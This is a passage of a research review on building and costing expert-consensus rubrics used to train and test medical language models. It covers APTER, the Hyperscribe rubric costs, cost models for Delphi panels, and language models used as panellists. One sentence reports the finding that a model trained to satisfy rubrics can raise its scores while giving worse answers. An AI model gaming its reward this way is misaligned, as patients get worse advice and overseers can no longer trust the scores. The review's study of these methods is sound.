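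Each item keeps the ID of the criterion it came from. If the model repeatedly fails items from the same criterion, even on different prompts, the system pauses the usual training and has the model learn from examples of good answers that address this weakness. Rubrics written separately for each prompt make this pattern harder to see, because a missed drug allergy and a missed pregnancy would look like unrelated failures.

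The experts review the hierarchy for gaps, overlaps and unclear wording. The paper's description of this review mentions no ratings, vote or panel size, and refers readers to supplementary material for the full procedure. It is more detailed about revision. Experts examine samples of answers on which they and the grader disagree, and decide where the fault lies. These invented examples show how that might work for the baby with a fever:

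| Source of the problem | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer | It suggests seeing a doctor if the fever lasts three days, and the grader is right to fail it | Leave the rubric alone |
| The grader | It fails "take her to hospital now" because the answer doesn't say "urgent" | Correct the grader |
| The rubric item | It requires an ambulance for every baby with a fever | Revise the item or its weight |
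| The reusable criteria | None of them covers how early in the answer the referral should appear | Propose a new criterion |

Changes to the reusable criteria take effect only between training runs, so the standard stays the same while a model is learning. A formal panel could rate the whole hierarchy before the first run, then meet between runs to re-rate the criteria that had caused problems. Rating 103 criteria at five minutes each would take just under nine hours. However, the panel would be approving only the reusable criteria, while language models would write the items that determine the reward. Panellists would therefore also need to check a sample of those items.

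Wang and colleagues trained three models with APTER and compared each with the original version on three medical tests:

| Model | HealthBench | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.95 to 49.91 | 58.99 to 60.35 | 54.82 to 55.39 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.90 to 60.32 | 63.94 to 64.02 | 58.64 to 58.70 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.26 to 70.71 | 76.42 to 83.62 | 68.01 to 68.47 |

Scores on HealthBench, which uses rubrics, rose by 15 to 18 points. With one exception, scores on the exam-style tests MedQA and MedMCQA rose by less than 1.5 points. The training may have taught the models to write fuller answers without adding much medical knowledge, and fuller answers would still be useful to patients. But a model that has learned to satisfy rubrics would also get higher rubric scores, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that such a model can give worse answers overall.

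Two details of the experiment may also have raised the HealthBench scores. The researchers used 500 of the benchmark's 5,000 items to decide which saved version of each model to keep, and the graders in medical training and in the final test both came from the Qwen family, so they may share some mistakes. A comparison with untrained models also can't separate the effect of the experts' criteria from that of training in general.

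### How the six systems compare

Of the six papers, only APTER trains a model on its criteria, and its main description of the method doesn't explain how the experts reached agreement. Only MedGPTEval describes collecting opinions repeatedly with anonymous feedback, but its developers did this to choose indicators for testing. The papers therefore provide no clear example of a training rubric that went through a full Delphi or RAND/UCLA process. In the table, "not described" means that the account of the method doesn't mention the step, although it may have taken place.

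| | NOHARM | MedDialogRubrics | ClinConsensus | CSEDB | MedGPTEval | APTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence supplied** | Not described | Guidelines for the drafting model | Guidelines for the authors | Not described | Literature review for the draft | Not described |
| **Independent rating** | Yes | Yes, keep or delete | No rating described | Not described | Separate opinions, no ratings described | Not described |
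| **People per criterion** | 3 | 3 | Author and reviewer | 12 for the indicators | 5 | Not described |
| **Feedback to raters** | Not described | Not described | Reviewer's corrections | Not described | Yes, anonymous | Not described |
| **Second rating** | Not described | Not described | Not described | Three rounds with different tasks | Repeated opinions | Not described |
| **Decision rule** | Unanimity for "severe" | Two "keep" votes | Not described | Not described | Unanimity | Not described |
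| **Dissent and dropout** | Overall concordance only | Not described | Not described | Not described | Not described | Not described |

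## What consensus costs compared with single-author criteria

Cost is probably one reason none of the six systems' criteria clearly went through a full panel. A developer with tens of thousands of criteria could easily spend millions of dollars on expert time. Having a single author write the criteria is much cheaper, and generating them with a language model costs almost nothing.

### The price of a single author

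Shah and colleagues give the most detailed figures. In their study, 20 clinicians wrote rubrics for Hyperscribe, software that turns recorded consultations into entries in the patient's record. Of the 823 cases, 736 came from real consultations and 87 were synthetic. For each case, a clinician compared three to five notes that the software had written under different settings, picked the best and the worst, and then wrote the criteria, either from scratch or by editing a starter rubric.

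Clinicians created 5,797 rubrics, but only about half consistently scored the best note above the worst. The study used 1,646 of them, two per case.

The work took 919 hours over five months, or 17.7 minutes for each of the 3,108 accepted rubrics. At $100 an hour, that is about $29.50 per rubric. Elsewhere the paper gives the number of accepted rubrics as 3,060, which would raise the cost to about $30. The cost rises more, to about $56 per rubric, if we count only the 1,646 that the study used.

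OpenAI's o3 model wrote one rubric per case for about $14 in total, or $0.02 each. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because its rubrics didn't have to pass the test. But even if nine in ten had failed and needed replacing, they would still have cost far less than the clinicians' rubrics.

The clinicians' rubrics had a median of five criteria, so each criterion cost about $5.90. Every rubric had to include one criterion on completeness and one on not repeating what was already in the chart. If those two took no time to write, the other three cost almost $10 each.

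The test may also have affected what the clinicians wrote. One described having to find "a distinction without meaningful difference" when the best and worst notes were too similar. A rubric that passes the test by exaggerating a trivial difference would also reward that difference in training.

### How much single authors disagree

Each version of the software produced ten notes per case, and Shah and colleagues compared how different rubrics ranked them. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau:

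**tau = (pairs of notes in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs**

A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship. These are the median results for the seven versions:

| Version of the software | Median rubric score | Tau between two clinicians | Tau between clinician and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.0% | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| New prompts and guardrails | 83.9% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
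| Structured parameters | 83.6% | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Section-based detection | 83.3% | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Newer language models | 94.7% | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Cheaper mix of models | 94.8% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Ten notes make 45 pairs. Ignoring ties, two clinicians' rubrics put about 35 of those pairs in the same order when tau is 0.57, and about 31 when it is 0.38. If these rubrics were training rewards, replacing one clinician's with the other's would reverse the preference in a fifth to a third of pairs. The true difference between authors may be larger, because both rubrics had to include the same two criteria.

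Agreement between clinicians fell when the notes improved. Shah and colleagues call this "ceiling compression". When most notes score close to 100%, small differences decide their order. The same thing could happen during training, so who writes the criteria may matter most when the model is already good.

For the last three versions, the model's rubrics agreed with a clinician's at least as well as two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. The paper attributes this partly to the ceiling and partly to improvement in the model's rubrics, because a ceiling alone should have lowered both kinds of agreement. But o3 apparently wrote its 823 rubrics only once, so the notes changed rather than the rubrics. Perhaps the clinicians aimed their criteria at faults in the notes they were shown, and later versions no longer had those faults. The model could not have done the same, because it worked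 only from the transcript and the patient's records.

Matching rankings also don't show that the model's criteria are medically sound. Two rubrics can rank notes identically for different reasons, as the paper acknowledges. The study concerns how faithfully a note records a conversation, which can be checked against the transcript, but there is no equivalent reference for deciding what a worried parent should be told.

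Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, paid for the clinicians' work, and four of the nine authors are its employees or contractors. The other five were clinicians who helped evaluate the rubrics. The company benefits if cheap automated testing looks trustworthy, so an independent replication would be valuable. The researchers call for one and plan to release the data.

### Published costs of panels and guidelines

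Researchers tend to report how long a Delphi or RAND/UCLA panel took but not what it cost, so prices are hard to find. Nello, Tedone and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements*, note that Delphi rounds often take two to six months. For *Consensus on Care Competencies for Community Citizens in Japan*, ten experts using the RAND/UCLA method completed two rounds between November 2022 and June 2023.

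*Development and validation of the Transgender Adolescent Stress Survey–Minority Stress (TASS-MS)* gives enough detail to estimate how long discussion takes. Six experts had an hour's training and three weeks to rate 155 possible survey questions. They then spent 15 hours in video meetings discussing the 123 questions that their ratings hadn't settled, or about 7.3 minutes per question.

The published costs of clinical guidelines cover much more than a panel. *When is good, good enough?* puts the direct cost of an American guideline at up to $200,000. *A cluster randomized controlled trial comparing three methods of disseminating practice guidelines* gives an older figure of up to $1 million for guidelines from national agencies. The 290 guidelines in *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* had a median of 9.5 recommendations. A $200,000 guideline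 of that length would cost about $21,000 per recommendation.

Much of this money probably pays for reviewing evidence. *Using the GRADE‐ADOLOPMENT framework in developing the Philippine national screening guideline recommendations* describes a team that produced 23 recommendations in six months, largely by adapting existing guidelines. Preparation took two months, the evidence summaries took three, and finalising the recommendations took one.

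### A cost model for one criterion

A developer can estimate a panel's cost from the time its members spend. The estimates below use the same $100 an hour as the Canvas study. The third column assumes 20 seconds per rating and two minutes of discussion. The last column uses published times where they exist. Fitch and colleagues report 150 to 200 ratings an hour, or 18 to 24 seconds each, and the figure of 7.3 minutes of discussion comes from the stress survey.

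| Step | People | Cost with assumed times | Cost with published times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the criterion | 1 | – | $5.90 |
| Rating it once | 3 | $1.70 | $1.50–2.00 |
| Rating it twice | 9 | $10 | $9–12 |
| Discussing it | 9 | $30 | $110 |

With the assumed times, a criterion that nine people rate twice and discuss costs about $46, including $5.90 for the author, which is nearly eight times the cost of using the author alone. Having three people rate the criterion once adds less than a third to the author's cost. At 20 seconds each, NOHARM's 12,747 ratings would have cost only about $7,000.

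Discussion is the largest and least certain cost. The neck pain panel took less than 40 seconds per rating, including discussion. At that pace, the time of nine panelists would cost under $10 per rating. But the panel rated each scenario four ways, so one discussion could cover several ratings. Rubric criteria for unrelated prompts would probably take longer to rate.

The rating times may also be too short for case-specific criteria. Fitch and colleagues' figure is for panellists who know the list and rate one scenario after another from the same grid. Panellists rating case-specific rubrics have to read a new prompt every few criteria. If reading the prompt takes two minutes and the rubric has five criteria, each rating takes 24 seconds longer, and the cost of having nine people rate a criterion twice rises from $10 to $22.

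The model also leaves out costs that don't depend on the number of criteria. Reading a RAND/UCLA literature review takes each panellist 5 to 10 hours, so nine panellists would cost $4,500 to $9,000 before rating anything. Writing the review takes at least six months, which comes to $48,000 at 160 hours a month and an assumed $50 an hour. Spread over the 73 shared criteria in *ClinConsensus*, that is about $660 per criterion, far more than the ratings and discussion cost. A short evidence summary would therefore save more than a smaller panel would.

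*MedDialogRubrics* has over 60,000 criteria. For a set of 60,000, the costs per criterion add up as follows:

| Step | Expert hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A language model writes them | 0 | About $240 |
| One author writes each | 3,540 | $354,000 |
| Three people rate each once | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| Nine people rate each twice | 6,000 | $600,000 |
| Nine people discuss each for two minutes | 18,000 | $1.8 million |
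| Nine people discuss each for 7.3 minutes | About 66,000 | $6.6 million |

Having single authors write the criteria and a full panel then discuss them briefly would cost about $2.75 million, without any evidence reviews. The same nine people would have to meet for 250 eight-hour days. A developer could divide the work among many panels, but each would need its own moderator, and the panels might apply different standards.

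Even paid experts may not give that much attention. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, describe 12 weeks with a university team that was building a chatbot to advise teachers. The teaching experts grew tired of repetitive tasks and found it hard to design evaluation criteria because they knew little about AI. Some worried about putting their knowledge into training data. When the team couldn't get enough examples from them, it turned to data augmentation. This was one small project, but a developer who wants a clinician to rate thousands of criteria should expect similar problems.

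### What the extra money buys

A panel is worth its cost if it prevents enough harm. A rough estimate is:

**value of a panel = prompts governed × fall in the chance of a bad criterion × harm per prompt**

Suppose a panel adds $40 to the cost of a criterion and lowers the chance that the criterion is bad from 10% to 5%. If the criterion applies to one prompt, the panel is worth its cost only if a bad criterion would do at least $800 of harm, because 5% of $800 is $40. If it applies to 1,000 prompts, 80 cents of harm per prompt is enough.

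Nobody has measured how much a panel lowers the chance of a bad rubric criterion, so the five percentage points are a guess. The improvement could be smaller, because the choice of experts can greatly affect a panel's decisions. The formula is still useful for comparing criteria. A shared criterion on when to advise emergency care applies to many prompts and could do serious harm if it is wrong, so it should go to a panel first. A criterion about reminding one parent to offer feeds can probably be left to its author.

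Some case-specific criteria also justify a panel because an error could do serious harm. An example is a criterion that rewards a particular drug dose for a newborn. A model that learns to give that dose may give it in similar cases, so the harm may extend beyond one prompt.

The most useful check also depends on the kind of mistake. Raters can reject a bad criterion, but they may not notice that an important one is missing. A second author working independently might include it. For a rubric of five criteria, hiring a second author costs about $29.50, while having three people rate each criterion once costs about $8. Comparing two authors' lists therefore makes most sense for prompts where an omission would be dangerous.

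### Mixed designs

A developer can use different methods for different criteria. Suppose 100 of the 60,000 criteria are shared and the rest are case-specific. Single authors could write all 60,000, and a full panel could then rate and discuss the shared ones. Three people could rate each case-specific criterion once and flag disputes, such as when one person rates a criterion 2 and another rates it 8. If they flagged 5% of these criteria, a full panel could settle the roughly 3,000 disputes. Nine people could then audit a random sample of the case-specific criteria.

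| Step | Criteria | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One author writes each criterion | 60,000 | $354,000 |
| Researchers review the evidence and nine panellists read it | 100 shared | $55,000 |
| Nine people rate twice and discuss for 7.3 minutes | 100 shared | $12,000 |
| Three people rate once | 59,900 case-specific | $100,000 |
| Nine people rate twice and discuss for two minutes | 3,000 disputed | $120,000 |
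| Nine people rate once | 1,000 at random | $5,000 |
| **Total** | | **$646,000** |

The mixed design costs less than a quarter of the $2.75 million for a full panel on every criterion, even though only the mixed design includes an evidence review. Its total depends heavily on how many criteria the raters flag, because each additional percentage point flagged adds about $24,000. If they flagged 30%, the disputes alone would cost about $720,000. A developer should try the screening on a few hundred criteria before setting the budget.

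The audit is cheap and catches mistakes that screening can miss because all three raters make them. If the nine auditors reject 40 of the 1,000 criteria, the developer can estimate that about 4% of the case-specific criteria are bad, with a margin of error of 1.2 percentage points, or roughly 1,700 to 3,100 criteria. The audit can't identify which ones, but if most of the rejected criteria came from one author or one medical topic, the developer would know where to look.

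Shah and colleagues also recommend using model-written rubrics for frequent, routine tests and checking those against clinicians' rubrics, with a language model applying both. They don't say what proportion of each is best. This advice is for testing software, where people can investigate a suspicious result before acting on it, whereas in training a bad rubric has already changed the model by the time anyone notices.

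Weights are another good use for a panel, because there are often few of them and they affect every score. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five language models score medical answers for seven kinds of harm. The researchers chose the seven weights themselves, from 0.25 for false or outdated information down to 0.05 for harm such as promoting pseudoscience. They recommend a formal Delphi study with clinicians and medical ethicists to check the weights. At 7.3 minutes per weight, a panel could discuss all seven in less than an hour.

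### Language models as panellists

A panel would cost the least if language models replaced all the people on it. *Synthetic Content Validation of Pediatric Trust Instruments Using Persona-Driven Large Language Models* reports that three human experts took two weeks to assess a set of questionnaire items, while language models playing experts took two hours. Saving that much time would make it practical to use a panel for every criterion in a large rubric, if the models' ratings could stand in for clinicians' ratings.

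The most favourable evidence comes from Google. Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and six senior sleep experts the same 20 statements about chronic insomnia. Gemini's position (support, oppose or neutral) matched that of the majority of the experts on 19 statements. On the remaining one, Gemini endorsed a newer class of sleeping drug without reservation, while the experts were divided and worried about the lack of long-term data.

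The experts and Gemini differed more in their reasons than in their ratings. The experts drew on their own experience, what was practical, and how treatment should change over time, but Gemini's output included no such reasons. These reasons matter for a rubric because they can show that correct advice would be useless to a parent at home at night.

Speed and Metwally also compared Gemini with six published consensus documents. The results section reports full agreement on 38 of 40 items (95%), but the discussion gives 84% of 32 items without explaining the difference. They told Gemini to use only sources from before each consensus, but an instruction can't remove what a model learned in training. The insomnia statements came from one of the six documents, so Gemini may have seen the published answers to those too.

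Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues (2026), in *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, found a much weaker match between AI and expert ratings. In mid-2024, they repeated a Delphi study on the future of AI in pathology, replacing the original 24 experts with ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3. Each model rated 180 statements five times at each of three randomness settings. The human panel had reached consensus on 78.3% of the statements. The models' repeated answers met the same consensus standard on 83% to 100% of them, but their median rating equalled the experts' on at most 46.7%.

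The high consensus was to be expected, because each "panel" was one model answering five times. With randomness set to zero, Llama 3's answers agreed on every statement, including all 39 that had divided the experts. Pantanowitz and colleagues warn that such consistency isn't evidence of validity. The original study may also have been in the models' training data, so even their modest match with the experts could be inflated. Newer models might match the experts better, but repeated answers from one model would still not amount to a panel.

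### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

Discussion between models doesn't solve the problem. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, simulated 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each simulated member started with a real participant's answer from before the discussion. Among the 45 groups in which every person had spoken, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement, while the simulated versions did so 85% of the time in the model's ordinary chat mode and 96% in its reasoning mode.

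The reasoning-mode groups usually agreed on the correct answer to the original puzzle. When Shao replaced its familiar letters and numbers with ordinary words, 99% of them still agreed, but 74% of all the groups agreed on a wrong answer. In another test, 91% of the reasoning-mode groups reached full agreement even though the simulated members couldn't see one another's messages. Most of their agreement therefore came from sharing a model, not from persuading one another. These percentages may not carry over to rating criteria, because the puzzle had a correct answer and most of the results come from one model.

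Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or had no bearing on another. The models often made the same mistakes on the same items. A standard formula converts that overlap into a number of independent votes:

**effective votes = judges ÷ (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation of errors)**

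The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost always have been right when they agreed. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel, or better.

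*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten models, which were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges even when they were unanimous. Two models that differed only in their random training seed shared more errors than the average pair, but changing the model family or prompt style didn't remove the shared errors. *AI-assisted assessment of the IFSO consensus on obesity management medications*, which put 31 expert statements to 11 models, was therefore right not to treat the models as 11 independent samples, because several shared designs or training data.

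Some researchers try to create variety by giving one model different roles. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a Delphi panel of 50 virtual experts, all copies of GPT-4o-mini, with roles such as economist or policy analyst. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) also assigns personas for diversity, and uses a language model as the mediator too. A role can change what a model writes about, but it doesn't give the model experience treating patients. If all 50 copies make the same mistake, their agreement could look like an overwhelming consensus.

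Human experts share errors too. Kohli's figure for human annotators was between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, higher than for the models but still well short of full independence. Nobody appears to have made the same calculation for clinicians rating rubric criteria. A panel of nine urologists might provide far fewer than nine independent votes, which is another reason to mix specialties.

Disagreement between models may still help decide which criteria people should check first, but the random audit needs to include criteria that every model approved.

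Language models may be more useful for helping a human panel than for replacing it. Nello and colleagues randomly divided 50 panellists into two groups, which rated the same 28 statements about RNA-based medicines. Between rounds, people revised the statements that the first group hadn't agreed on. For the second group, language models summarised the evidence and drafted the revisions, and two researchers checked them.

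| Revision by | Statements with consensus in round 1 | Statements with consensus in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20 of 28 | 26 of 28 |
| Language models, with human checks | 13 of 28 | 24 of 28 |

The number of statements reaching consensus rose by 6 after people revised 8 and by 11 after the models revised 15, so the two methods did about equally well. The groups differed more in the first round, when both saw identical wording, than in the second. With only 28 statements, the study can't rule out a moderate difference between the methods. It also measured agreement, which a reviser can raise by making a statement vaguer.

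Nello and colleagues conclude that the models substantially reduced manual work, but they didn't record the reviewers' time or the cost. A developer who tries this should time both methods on a sample of criteria, including the time people spend checking the models' summaries against the original comments.
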